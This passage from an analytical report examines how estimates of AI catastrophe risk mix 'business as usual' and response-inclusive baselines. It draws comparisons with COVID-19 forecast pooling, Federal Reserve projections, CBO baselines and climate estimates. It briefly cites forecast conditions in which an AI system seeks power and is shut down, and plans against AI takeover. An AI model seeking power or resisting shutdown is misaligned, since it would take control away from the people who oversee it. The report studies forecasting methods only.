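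The forecasters also considered a future trial in which LLMs made people five times as successful at laboratory work. They thought the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high given that result. Attackers need more than laboratory skill, which probably explains much of the gap between the two increases. But the result would also cause alarm, and the forecasters may have allowed for how governments and companies would respond.

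### When a warning changes both numbers

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration met in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. One way to do this is to ask how each person's forecast would change if some event happened first. A series of increasingly serious AI accidents is a natural choice, but it would both be evidence that AI is dangerous and make a response more likely.

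For someone already worried about AI, the second effect can be stronger. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% without a response and 6% with one, and thinks a response is 50% likely, so her forecast is 18%. After the accidents, she thinks AI is more dangerous and raises the two risks to 40% and 8%. But she also becomes more confident that governments will act and raises the chance of a response to 90%, so her forecast falls to 11.2%.

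A skeptic might start with risks of 1% without a response and 0.2% with one, and already think that society is 90% likely to respond to any real danger, for a forecast of 0.28%. He learns mostly about AI from the same accidents. If he raises the risks to 5% and 1% and keeps the chance of a response at 90%, his forecast rises fivefold to 1.4%. The two people's forecasts differed by a factor of 64 before the accidents and differ by a factor of 8 afterward, having moved in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the forecasts might conclude that the accidents had reassured the worried person about AI, when she now thinks it is more dangerous.

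Other events weaken society's ability to respond. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to suggest events that would be especially informative about AI risk and to arrange them in a simplified diagram of how one affects another. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts as well as generalist forecasters. One of the events is an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030, which presumably means that a government loses control of some of its own functions to AI. If this happened, the worried person might raise her risks to 40% without a response and 8% with one, as before, but lower the chance of a response to 20%, because the event would have weakened the institutions that need to respond. Her forecast would then rise to 33.6%, three times her forecast in the previous case, although she has learned the same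 amount about the danger of AI in both.

(All these probabilities are invented to show how the two effects combine.)

Several other events from the study, which the prediction-market site Mantic reproduces, combine danger and response in a single condition. One is that developers or authorities shut down an AI system before 2050 because it is seeking power. If this happens, forecasters learn both that an AI system sought power and that people noticed and could stop it. If it never happens, perhaps no system sought power, or perhaps some did and nobody noticed. An expert could reasonably find either outcome reassuring, and the size of the change in their estimate in each case would not show which belief caused it.

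Another of the events isolates the effect of the response better. In it, an AI catastrophe occurs before 2050 and the response is not insufficient. This can be compared with a catastrophe followed by an insufficient response. Both cases include the catastrophe that serves as a warning, so they differ only in what society does afterward. But it is hard to decide what counts as insufficient. If people judge a response by whether it prevents the final disaster, an insufficient response leads to disaster by definition, and the answers can't be used to work out what governments should do. A usable question would have to name the measures in advance.

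Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting site, is based on the same study. Participants forecast whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They also forecast whether each of four nearer-term events will happen, and estimate the long-run risk both if it does and if it doesn't. For each event, this gives all four quantities in the formula from the first section, with the event in place of the response, so readers can check the answers against one another. If someone thinks an event is 30% likely and puts the risk at 4% with it and 0.5% without it, their overall forecast has to be 1.55%. If they instead give 0.5%, at least one of their answers is wrong.

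Such a check can catch mistakes, but it can't show what a response would achieve, because the answers are conditional and not causal.

### Two answers from the same person

Suppose one expert puts a risk at 40% under business as usual and 10% with mitigations, and another puts it at 12% and 10%. If a survey asked only about the risk with mitigations, the two would agree completely, and if it asked only about business as usual, the first would seem more than three times as worried as the second. Neither question alone would reveal their most important disagreement, which is about how much mitigations would help. The first expert thinks mitigations would remove three quarters of the risk, and would probably support spending a great deal on them, while the second thinks they would make little difference.

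The comparison is also less sensitive to each person's habits with numbers. Some people rarely go above 5% for anything and others start at 20%, but if both say that mitigations would halve the risk, they agree about the mitigations. This is a reason to calculate each expert's ratio and see how the ratios vary, instead of dividing one average by another. Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public, so other researchers could do this for the Delphi study. They could also check whether the experts who are most worried under business as usual expect the most from mitigations, which the averages don't show. It would help if a future round also asked, for each risk, how likely governments and companies are to make these mitigation efforts by 2030, and how likely catastrophic harm is overall, with no scenario attached.

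## Forecasts combined under different policy assumptions in other fields

Nobody can check the Delphi panel's answers until 2030, and even then at most one of its two scenarios will have happened. Epidemiologists, central bankers, budget analysts and climate economists have also had to compare or combine forecasts that assume different policies or behavior, and some of their forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

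### Two ways of pooling COVID-19 forecasts

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many modeling teams every week and combined them into one. The hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts that allowed for every way the epidemic might change. These correspond to what this report calls response-inclusive estimates of AI catastrophe.

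Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths were clearly asked for a plain forecast, but most gave something else, so their forecasts did not share a baseline. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models relied on explicit or implicit assumptions about how policies, behavior and the virus would develop. Some included the estimated effect of current or possible future policies, while others assumed that current trends would continue. Of the 28 models evaluated, only seven explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behavior would change during the forecast period.

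The combined forecast still did well. Cramer and colleagues scored predictions of weekly deaths made between April 2020 and October 2021, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. Each prediction gave ranges with stated probabilities, and the score penalized wide ranges and outcomes that fell outside them. The combined forecast had 39% less error than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level. The best single model had 37% less, and nine models did no better than the baseline. The combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time.

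These scores are good evidence for pooling, but they don't show whether mixing assumptions helped or hurt. Testing that would require comparing the hub's forecast with a pool of the same models under a single assumption, and the hub ran no such experiments. Comparing the seven models that expected behavior to change with the others wouldn't answer the question either. Cramer and colleagues warn that differences in how teams built and validated their models would confound such comparisons.

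The forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. If the main problem had been that the models left out people's growing caution, the forecasts should have been too high while deaths were rising, so other errors must have mattered more.

Differing policy assumptions probably did less harm because the forecasts looked only four weeks ahead. Many of the people who die of COVID-19 in the next four weeks have already caught it, so a new policy can't prevent their infections. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks as at one, mainly because their models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise again.

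Researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 to make projections over longer horizons. The organizers set the assumptions before teams made their projections. In most rounds, they combined two levels of each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant, to make four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then made projections for every scenario, covering 12 to 52 weeks, and the hub pooled each scenario's projections separately.

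A projection based on a scenario can miss because the model is wrong or because the scenario didn't come true, and the two errors can cancel. To separate them, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first excluded all weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant in the United States. For the remaining weeks, they selected the scenario or scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and the measured properties of the variants. They then judged the models on these "plausible scenario-weeks", which made up 31% of the total.

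On that test, the pooled projections had 58% less error in predicting deaths than a model that assumed no change from current levels. Their 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths 78% of the time, compared with a median of 42% for single models. Pooling corrected much of the individual models' overconfidence, though coverage was still well short of 95%.

The separation was imperfect. If the models were well calibrated and Howerton and colleagues had identified the right scenarios, the projections from plausible scenario-weeks should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections based on less realistic assumptions came closer to what happened.

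The assumptions most like society's response to AI were the hardest to check. Several early rounds varied how far the public would keep up distancing and similar measures. Howerton and colleagues found no data detailed enough to show which of those scenarios had occurred, so they treated them all as realistic. Two rounds in 2021 assumed a range of transmissibility that included the Delta variant's actual value, but their projections still missed the timing and size of its wave. One likely reason is that people changed their behavior when cases fell in early summer, although vaccine protection also faded faster than expected.

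For deaths, the pooled scenario projections had about twice the error of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. But the four-week forecasts could usually draw on much more recent data, so this doesn't show that mixing assumptions works better than fixing them. In a fair test, the same teams would produce both a plain forecast and a projection under each scenario, on the same day and for the same weeks. It would also be useful to rerun the old models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred, as Howerton and colleagues suggest.

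### The Federal Reserve's median

The Forecast Hub asked for plain forecasts but received ones that rested on mixed assumptions. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, deliberately asks for different assumptions. For its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), each participant in the interest-rate committee projected growth, unemployment and inflation based on their own view of appropriate policy. In 2020 the Federal Reserve defined appropriate policy as the path that the participant considers most likely to meet their own interpretation of the bank's legal goals of maximum employment and stable prices.

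A participant who expects her colleagues to outvote her still describes an economy in which her own policy prevails. Her projection therefore assumes a policy she does not expect, and her colleagues' projections may assume different ones. An AI survey would have the same problem if it asked each expert to estimate the risk of catastrophe assuming that governments adopt the policies that expert favors.

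The median of such projections need not describe a path that anyone thinks possible. Suppose a committee has three members, who all agree that higher interest rates reduce inflation:

| Member | Appropriate interest rate | Inflation at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5% | 2% |
| David | 4% | 3% |
| Elena | 3% | 2% |
| Median | 4% | 2% |

None of the three members expects a 4% interest rate to bring 2% inflation, but someone who reads the bottom row will conclude that the committee does. Carla thinks it takes a 5% rate to get inflation down to 2%, so inflation would be higher at 4%. David expects 3% inflation at a 4% rate. Elena thinks a 3% rate is enough to reach 2% inflation, so a 4% rate would push it lower. Each median correctly summarizes its own column, but the two medians come from different people with different theories and policies.

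Critics have objected to the projections on similar grounds. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve when it introduced them in 2007, said they would serve partly as a forecast. Angry Bear's *Fed's Summary of Economic Projections isn't living up to its promises* complains that they bundle together 19 forecasts based on 19 views of appropriate policy, while markets want the Federal Reserve's own forecast. Investors pay most attention to the "dot plot", a chart of the interest rate each official considers appropriate. The Wall Street Journal's *The Federal Reserve's Dot Plot Predicament* said the interest in whether its median showed one or two rate cuts for 2025 bordered on the absurd, and reported that some officials were ready to rethink the exercise.

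Marc to Market's *Bernanke Suggests How to Use the Dot Plots* (2016) summarizes Bernanke's defense of the projections, which is that they are not unconditional forecasts, a consensus or a commitment. At the end of 2015, the dots showed four interest-rate increases for the following year, which did not happen. In Bernanke's view, this was not a broken promise, because the dots had only shown what officials thought appropriate at the time. Brookings reported that, while still chairman, he called the projections "inputs into a committee process". The economics blog Money and Banking (2019) also defended the dot plot against its critics, arguing that prediction is hard and that the dots are simply a collection of individual views.

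That defense works for the individual dots, which show how far officials disagree about policy. It is weaker for the median, which people naturally read as the institution's forecast. A table with each official's interest rate beside that official's inflation and unemployment projections would preserve the range of views and show which rate goes with which projections.

### Budgets under current law

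The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the United States Congress, uses one fixed assumption in its economic forecast, that current laws generally stay the same but changes already scheduled in them take effect (CBO 2025). For example, taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes in 2025 but only $10,000 after 2029, and the forecast includes that drop. Ord found it hard to say whether business as usual means today's policies or the course they are on, and CBO's rule settles this for legislation. CBO also gives cutoff dates for the policies it includes. Its September 2025 projections include tariffs in place on 19 August and other administrative actions taken by 28 August.

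Unlike CBO, the president's administration assumes that its proposed budget will become law, while private forecasters make their own assumptions and may anticipate changes in the law (CBO 2013). In 2009 and 2010, these differences caused CBO's two-year growth forecasts to diverge noticeably from the others. An average of all three would have combined CBO's business-as-usual projection, the administration's projection under its preferred policies, and private forecasts of what would actually happen.

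Different policy assumptions have made little visible difference to the accuracy of economic forecasts over several decades. CBO (2023) compared CBO's record with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. For two-year growth forecasts from 1980 to 2021, the typical error (root mean square) was 1.3 percentage points for both CBO and the Blue Chip consensus, and 1.5 for the administration.

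The policy assumption may still matter. All the forecasters' largest errors came from events such as recessions, oil-price changes and the pandemic, which could easily hide the effect of a tax law. CBO has also warned that comparisons can mislead people who overlook its current-law assumption, and that the assumption is more likely to affect details such as shares of taxable income than overall growth.

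The 2025 tariffs had a much more visible effect on the budget. CBO (2026) calculated that its January 2025 baseline, as later updated, had overestimated that fiscal year's deficit by $101 billion. Without customs duties, it had underestimated the deficit by $13 billion. CBO's projection of the rest of the budget was therefore nearly right, and most of the error came from a policy that the baseline did not include. CBO still counts the effects of unusual administrative changes like these as projection errors, because they can be hard to separate from other effects. But it published the result both with and without customs duties so that readers could separate them, much as Howerton and colleagues did for COVID-19.

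### Emissions as policy evolves

A current-law baseline helps legislators see what a new bill would change. Climate economists estimating the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide need a different baseline, because the damage depends on what the rest of the world emits over centuries. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) uses ten experts' estimates of global emissions up to 2300 under a case called "Evolving Policies". The experts were asked to use their own views of how policy would develop, so their estimates are response-inclusive. Rennert and colleagues chose this case partly because the US government judges a regulation by what it adds to other policies and conditions, including future ones.

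If the economy grows at a middling rate, the experts generally saw policy, including whether countries keep their Paris Agreement pledges, as the main influence on emissions. Yet their median estimates for 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, or from less than half the current level to over 30% above it. Rennert and colleagues could pool these estimates because every expert had answered the same question. In the pooled projection, median emissions fall by roughly half by 2100.

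As in the AI surveys, a single estimate from each expert doesn't show how much they expect new policy to achieve. That would require a second estimate that assumes current policies stay the same.

The study did vary economic growth, and the experts' answers show why subtracting a fixed amount for policy can be wrong. Several experts thought rapid growth would raise emissions at first but later lead to more ambitious policies and a faster move away from fossil fuels. Slow growth would hold emissions down but also make governments less ambitious. As in the example of visible and hidden danger, the problem and the response change together, and an expert who considers both at once can allow for that.

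Rennert and colleagues also tested the experts on 11 questions with known answers, to give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Five of the ten experts passed the standard statistical threshold, which is unusually good for such panels. The test is a reasonable way to identify overconfident experts, but it can't identify which experts understand the politics of the next century.

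### What carries over to AI catastrophe

AI surveys can adopt the Scenario Modeling Hub's practice of fixing the assumption before pooling, because the reason for it is logical and doesn't depend on a record of past forecasts. They can also borrow CBO's way of writing a baseline, with questions that name the laws and regulations in force on a certain date and specify whether scheduled changes take effect. This would be harder for AI than for taxes, since much of present practice consists of voluntary policies that companies can drop at any time. The questions would have to list the most important of these policies and whether they continue.

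Panels that ask several questions about AI can have the same problem as the Federal Reserve's projections. A panel might report a median probability that governments will restrict dangerous systems and a median risk of catastrophe, even if no single panelist gave both estimates.

The accuracy of the pooled COVID-19 forecasts gives little reason to accept mixed assumptions in forecasts about AI. Cramer and colleagues had more than half a million individual predictions to score, so they could see that the pooled forecast was accurate regardless of what its members had assumed. No such series of outcomes exists for AI catastrophe, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts after human extinction. The assumptions also matter more over several decades than over four weeks, because a government's response over the longer period could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

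Long horizons also make business-as-usual estimates almost impossible to test. In half of the Scenario Modeling Hub's 14 published rounds, unanticipated variants made the assumptions outdated, on average 22 weeks into the projections. A business-as-usual estimate for 2100 assumes no adaptive response from society for about 75 years. Society will almost certainly respond long before then, and after that no outcome can show whether the estimate was right.

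Forecasters could get some feedback by predicting smaller harms over a year or two under specific policies, such as losses from AI-enabled fraud with and without a reporting rule. The results would show who predicts such harms well and who correctly judges whether governments will act. But fraud is common, and people who forecast it well may be no better than others at forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

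## Converting estimates to a common baseline

Careful wording can keep future surveys from mixing baselines, but many existing estimates assume different ones. Anyone combining them has to convert them to a common baseline or keep them separate. The caption of *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a caution about comparing its figures directly but no method for adjusting them. No published study seems to have converted a collection of AI catastrophe estimates to one baseline, though Shah did it informally for two numbers when he compared his own estimate with Ord's.

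*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) comes closest to a common baseline. It reviews 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including AI, and says it will generally assume that every estimate is business as usual. This gives the estimates the same label without changing the numbers. It would mislabel an estimate like Ord's 1 in 6, which already includes a response, and a reader might then discount it for that response a second time.

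The methods below run from asking people again, which assumes very little, to fitting a statistical model, which assumes a great deal.

### Asking again, or pooling separately

The most reliable way to find out what an estimate assumes is to ask the person who gave it. A follow-up needs three questions: whether the original number allowed for society's response, what the person's forecast is now, and what the risk would be if society did nothing beyond what it was doing on a stated date. Each person's answers provide their own response factor, so nobody has to guess it.

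This works only for people whom researchers can identify and who will reply. Some will answer the first question with "I didn't think about it", and others may think of an assumption afterward that makes their number look sensible. People also change their minds, so an expert who gave 20% in 2022 and gives 30% now may not be able to reconstruct the forecast she would have made in 2022 under the common baseline. Researchers could use her current response factor to convert the old number, but only if her view of society's response has stayed much the same.

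A follow-up doesn't need to be large, because comparing answers from the same person removes much of the noise that comes from comparing different people. Saeri and colleagues compared each expert's severity ratings with and without mitigations, and found a statistically significant drop for all 24 risks, including one that only 34 experts rated.

A compiler who can't reach the experts can sort their estimates into three groups (business as usual, response-inclusive and unstated) and report an average for each. This requires only a label for each estimate. The drawback is that the groups contain different people. Of the eight people in the earlier table of public statements, three gave forecasts that include society's response, and their average is about 40% if "below 1%" counts as 1%. The four whose assumptions are unknown average about 18%, using the middle of Hinton's lower range and 10%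 for Hubinger's "above 10%". The first average is higher partly because that group includes Critch, at 80%, and the definitions of catastrophe also differ, so the gap doesn't show that allowing for a response doubles the risk.

The ratio between two groups' averages is therefore not a response factor. Combining averages can be a problem even within one group. Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying a survey's median probability of superintelligence by its median probability that superintelligence causes extinction can give a substantially different result from the group's median for the two together. Dividing a median forecast by a median business-as-usual estimate has the same problem, so a response factor should come only from people who gave both numbers.

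### Bounding the answer

A compiler who needs one average but doesn't know the exact response factors can still calculate the range the average must fall within. This requires a range for the factor and a label for as many estimates as possible.

Suppose three experts report 40%, 10% and 20%. The first estimate assumes business as usual, the second includes the expected response, and the third expert didn't say which kind theirs was. Assume that the third estimate is one of these two kinds, and that each expert's response factor is between 0.4 and 0.8.

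To find the average forecast, the compiler multiplies the first expert's 40% by the factor, which gives 16% to 32%, and leaves the second expert's 10% unchanged. The third expert's 20% also stays unchanged if it was a forecast, but becomes 8% to 16% if it assumed business as usual, so its full range is 8% to 20%. Averaging the three lowest values and then the three highest gives a range of 11.3% to 20.7%.

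The business-as-usual average requires the opposite conversion. The 40% estimate stays the same, the 10% estimate becomes 12.5% to 25% when divided by the factor, and the 20% estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

| | First expert (40%) | Second expert (10%) | Third expert (20%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 16–32% | 10% | 8–20% | 11.3–20.7% |
| Business as usual | 40% | 12.5–25% | 20–50% | 24.2–38.3% |

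The plain average of the three reports is 23.3%, which lies in neither range. This doesn't depend on the limits of 0.4 and 0.8. As long as nobody expects the response to make things worse, converting mixed answers into forecasts can only lower them, and converting them into business-as-usual estimates can only raise them. The plain average is therefore the highest the average forecast could be and the lowest the business-as-usual average could be. The same holds for the median and the geometric mean of odds, since neither falls when someone's answer rises.

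Conversion also gives a cautious way to read surveys that don't mention society's response. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the mean answer to the general question about extinction was 18.3%. If every respondent gave either a forecast that accounts for society's response or a business-as-usual estimate, their average forecast was at most 18.3% and their average business-as-usual estimate was at least 18.3%. If forecasts are 0.4 to 0.8 times business-as-usual estimates, the average forecast could be as low as 7.3%. The average business-as-usual estimate could be as high as about 46%, or somewhat less because some converted answers would exceed 100% and have to be capped. These ranges are wide because we don't know which kind of estimate each respondent gave.

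Bounds also show which question is most worth asking. If the third expert in the example said her 20% assumed business as usual, the range for the business-as-usual average would shrink from 14 points to 4 (24.2–28.3%), but if she said it was a forecast, the range would still be more than 12 points wide.

The weak point is that someone has to choose the range for the factor, and the result is wrong if the true factors lie outside it. The bounds also fail if the number whose assumption is unstated is neither kind of estimate. Shah's 10%, for instance, excludes longtermists' work but includes everyone else's.

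### Borrowing another person's factor

Applying the same response factor to everyone gives a single number instead of a range. The compiler multiplies business-as-usual estimates by the factor to get forecasts, or divides forecasts by it to get business-as-usual estimates. This method works only if every estimate is labeled as one kind or the other and the factor holds for people who never supplied one.

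The similar ratios from Ord, Shah and the Delphi panel are weak evidence for a single response factor. Ord's totals imply 0.5, Shah's estimates imply 0.5 to 0.6, and the Delphi ratios for the six risks with published averages run from 0.42 to 0.71. But Ord considered every existential risk over a century and everything he expects humanity to do, while Shah counted only longtermists' work on AI as the response. The Delphi panel considered much smaller catastrophes over five years and assumed that pragmatic efforts to prevent them would definitely happen. If such efforts are only 50% likely, and no more likely when the danger is greater, the panel's ratios become response factors of 0.71 to 0.86, noticeably higher than Ord's or Shah's. The similarity may also reflect guesswork, since people tend to say "about half" when they have little idea, and Shah called his own adjustment "very made up".

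A few people gave estimates both with and without a response, so we can check how well Ord's factor predicts their answers. The fourth column of this table takes each person's estimate without a response and halves it. The last column applies Ord's adjustment to the odds instead. His estimates of 1 in 3 without a response and 1 in 6 with one are odds of 1 to 2 and 1 to 5, so the response multiplies the odds by 0.4.

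| Person | Without the response | Own answer with it | Halving | Odds × 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, original | 10% | 5% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Shah, revised | 15% | 9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Gleave | 65% | 35% | 32.5% | 42.6% |
| Critch | 90% | 80% | 45% | 78.3% |

Halving the probability works well for Shah and Gleave but is far off for Critch. Reversing it can also give an impossible probability, since dividing Critch's 80% by 0.5 gives 160%. Adjusting the odds can't produce a probability above 100%, and it comes close to Critch's answer if his "more than 90%" is treated as 90%, but starting from 95% would give 88%. This method is less accurate than halving for both Gleave and Shah.

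Neither rule follows from the theory. A response with a 50% chance of removing all the danger would halve a 90% risk and a 10% risk alike. The odds rule may fit Critch's estimates because people who think catastrophe is almost certain also tend to doubt that a response would come or work. That is a guess about how people's beliefs are related, and it can't be tested with three people chosen because they happened to give both numbers. The table also uses the midpoints of Gleave's ranges, and his second number assumes median safety efforts, which may not be what he expects.

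A more basic difficulty is that one person can have several factors for how much effort reduces risk, depending on the baseline. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort against AI takeover. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on it, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. The estimated risk of takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so moving from E to A would remove about nine tenths of the risk. Someone who thinks companies already do roughly what Plan D describes would start from a lower risk and get a different factor. A forecast would also require the probability of each plan.

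Borrowing a factor is therefore reasonable for a rough check, such as whether different baselines could explain a twofold disagreement. An estimate converted this way shouldn't be the only figure published.

### Treating the assumption as a hidden variable

A modeler can try to infer statistically what each expert assumed. In the simplest model, each expert reports their business-as-usual estimate, b, with probability s, and otherwise reports their forecast, m times b. The modeler chooses a plausible distribution of b among experts, and perhaps of m as well, then finds the values of s, m and the average b that make the actual answers most likely. The fitted model gives the average business-as-usual estimate, the average forecast, and the probability that any particular answer was a business-as-usual estimate.

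*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model that takes in the differing views of several experts. The paper uses simple methods to combine those views and calls the subject ripe for new techniques. A hidden-variable model would be one such technique, but it needs information that a list of percentages doesn't contain.

A mean of 22.5%, for example, could come from a group whose business-as-usual estimates average 30%, if half the members reported those estimates, the rest reported forecasts, and the response factor is 0.5. It could also come from a group whose business-as-usual estimates average 25%, if 80% of members reported them and the factor is the same. The average forecast would be 15% in the first group and 12.5% in the second.

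The model can use the distribution of the estimates as well as their mean. If the estimates form two clusters, one at about twice the other, the model may assign the higher cluster to a business-as-usual baseline even when the clusters have another cause. People tend to give round numbers, and 5%, 10% and 20% are each double the one before, so rounding alone can produce the pattern expected from a response factor of one half. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool, and so give low estimates, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. A model that allows only for different baselines would wrongly attribute this disagreement to them.

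A randomized survey could estimate what share of respondents read the standard, ambiguous wording as assuming business as usual. It would give a third of respondents the standard wording, tell a third to assume business as usual, and ask a third for a forecast. If the business-as-usual group averaged 16%, the forecast group 8% and the standard-wording group 13%, then presumably five eighths of the people who saw the standard wording read it as business as usual. With 900 people in each group and answers as scattered as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the margin of error on that share would be roughly 25 percentage points either way. The share would be useful mainly for reinterpreting older surveys that used the same wording, because the new survey would already have measured the business-as-usual estimate and the forecast directly.

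### Why a baseline needs a date

Beard and colleagues define business as usual as people continuing to reduce risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. Under that definition, each estimate has its own baseline, so estimates from different years can't be averaged without further adjustment.

Business as usual for AI differs a lot between years. Someone who gave a business-as-usual estimate in 2020 was imagining a world without the export controls and safety institutes that Ord lists in *The Precipice Revisited*, or the American suspension in June 2026 of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Safety practices can also weaken, as when Anthropic dropped a safety pledge.

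Some changes are known in advance. When Ord gave his talk in February 2024, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire in two years and could not be renewed again. Anyone making a business-as-usual estimate of nuclear risk that day would have had to state whether they assumed the treaty would lapse on schedule or its limits would somehow continue. Anyone estimating AI risk needs to state the same assumption about temporary laws and voluntary commitments.

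The response factor also changes with the date. Suppose that in 2020 an expert put the risk at 30% under business as usual and forecast 15% given the response she expected, for a factor of 0.5. By 2026, governments have done about half of what she expected, so she puts the risk under present practice at 20%. She still expects them to do the rest, so her forecast is still 15% and her factor is now 0.75. A modeler who applied her 2020 factor to her 2026 estimate would get 10%, which is too low because the 20% already accounts for the measures taken since 2020.

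Updating an old estimate also requires separating what society has done from what people have learned, as in Ord's climate example. A response factor should include lower emissions but not better knowledge of how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide.

Ord describes three developments in AI that affect an estimate in different ways. The first is a change in the technology. The leading systems in 2019 were game-playing agents, trained to beat an opponent and given no information about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about human values and are not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents from them. If an estimate fell for this reason, the drop would not be due to society's response to the danger. The other two developments are the race between the largest technology companies, which made things worse,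 and governments' new interest in AI, which made them better. Ord gave no number for any of the three, so anyone else converting his 2020 estimate to a 2024 baseline would have to decide how much each one mattered.

A single event can change several quantities at once. Before Covid, a new vaccine typically took many years to develop, and experts expected one for Covid to take at least two. Several were ready within one year. That speed is a reason to think a response to the next pandemic would work better, which lowers a. But the weak spending on pandemic defenses afterward is a reason to think a response is less likely, which lowers r. These changes could offset each other and leave an expert's forecast the same, even though the expert had learned a good deal about how society responds.

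It therefore seems wiser to label each business-as-usual estimate with its year and average only those from about the same time, rather than adjust old ones to the present.

### Choosing a baseline for the purpose

An insurer or a small country preparing for disasters can do little about how AI develops. It needs a forecast that accounts for how governments are likely to respond, so an estimate that assumes they won't respond is no use to it.

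Someone judging a policy needs a different baseline, which leaves out that policy and includes everything else people are expected to do. Suppose the risk is 40% with no new measures. Companies are certain to adopt stricter testing, which will halve it to 20%, and a proposed law would halve whatever remains. The law would remove 10 percentage points, but an analyst who started from 40% would credit it with removing 20. Starting from the overall forecast is also wrong, because that forecast already includes the chance that the law passes. If that chance is 50%, the forecast is 15%, and halving it would credit the law with only 7.5 points.

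A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects that AI has no well-defined baseline without mitigation. For asteroids, the commenter argues, it is easy to leave out human action and ask how likely an impact would be. That is also the right question, because an estimate that assumed a successful defense could make the defense look unnecessary. But AI poses no risk without human action, because people build the systems. The commenter adds that forecasters seem to imagine capabilities improving while safety stands still, although companies make their products more controllable and reliable as a normal part of development.

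In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thinks that most practical work on making AI behave as its developers intend also makes it more capable and attractive to customers, and so speeds up its development. If so, removing "safety work" would also remove some of the progress that makes AI dangerous. This is a problem for the Delphi study's baseline, in which nobody adds mitigations specific to AI, because an improvement that stops a chatbot from ignoring instructions is a mitigation and also makes the product better.

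The objection rules out a baseline with no mitigation at all. It is weaker against a baseline that includes whatever companies would do for commercial reasons and excludes only what they would do because of new laws, public pressure or concern about catastrophe. Experts would disagree about which measures to exclude, but they could at least answer the same question. For many policy decisions, comparing two specified courses of action is clearer still, and neither has to be "business as usual".

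### Whether to pool at all

The usual case for pooling estimates is that hard data are scarce and each expert knows something different. Clemen and Winkler (1999), reviewing ways to combine experts' probability distributions, say the reason for using several experts is simply to obtain as much information as possible. Errors that differ from person to person also tend to cancel out.

Averaging cancels out individual errors only if people judge independently. Beard and colleagues note that researchers often fill in surveys at conferences and belong to close-knit communities, so they may share biases. Beard and colleagues rate simple averaging as moderately rigorous but poor at handling uncertainty and of little use for policy, and they recommend structured methods such as Delphi studies. Nielsen is more pessimistic about independence. He sees few people change their minds about large questions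 of AI risk because of evidence, and thinks only their friends' views are likely to move them. An average of such opinions would depend heavily on how many members of each camp answered.

*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) discusses pooling expert estimates in climate research. Pooling is hardest to justify when experts disagree about how the world works, because the share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that the theory is true. Suppose half of a panel thinks today's methods will control much more capable AI and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, while the other half thinks they will fail and puts it at 60%. The average is 31%. A government that accepts this figure might choose moderately strict safeguards, which the first group would consider needless and the second useless. Looking at the two views separately would at least prompt someone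 to ask what evidence could decide between them. Converting the estimates to a common baseline doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement, because both groups may already be assuming the same response from society.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the individual numbers as well as the average. They argue that a probability needs some basis, and that AI extinction has no past cases to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' answers was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. Track records can't settle whom to trust, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI extinction, and because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Under a common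 scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay's claim that restricting AI would probably increase it can't be made with confidence either, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, but the averages are still unreliable. The estimates differ by a factor of 100, and a conversion that changes them by a factor of two can't fix that. It only keeps compilers from adding an avoidable error to the errors that nobody knows how to remove.

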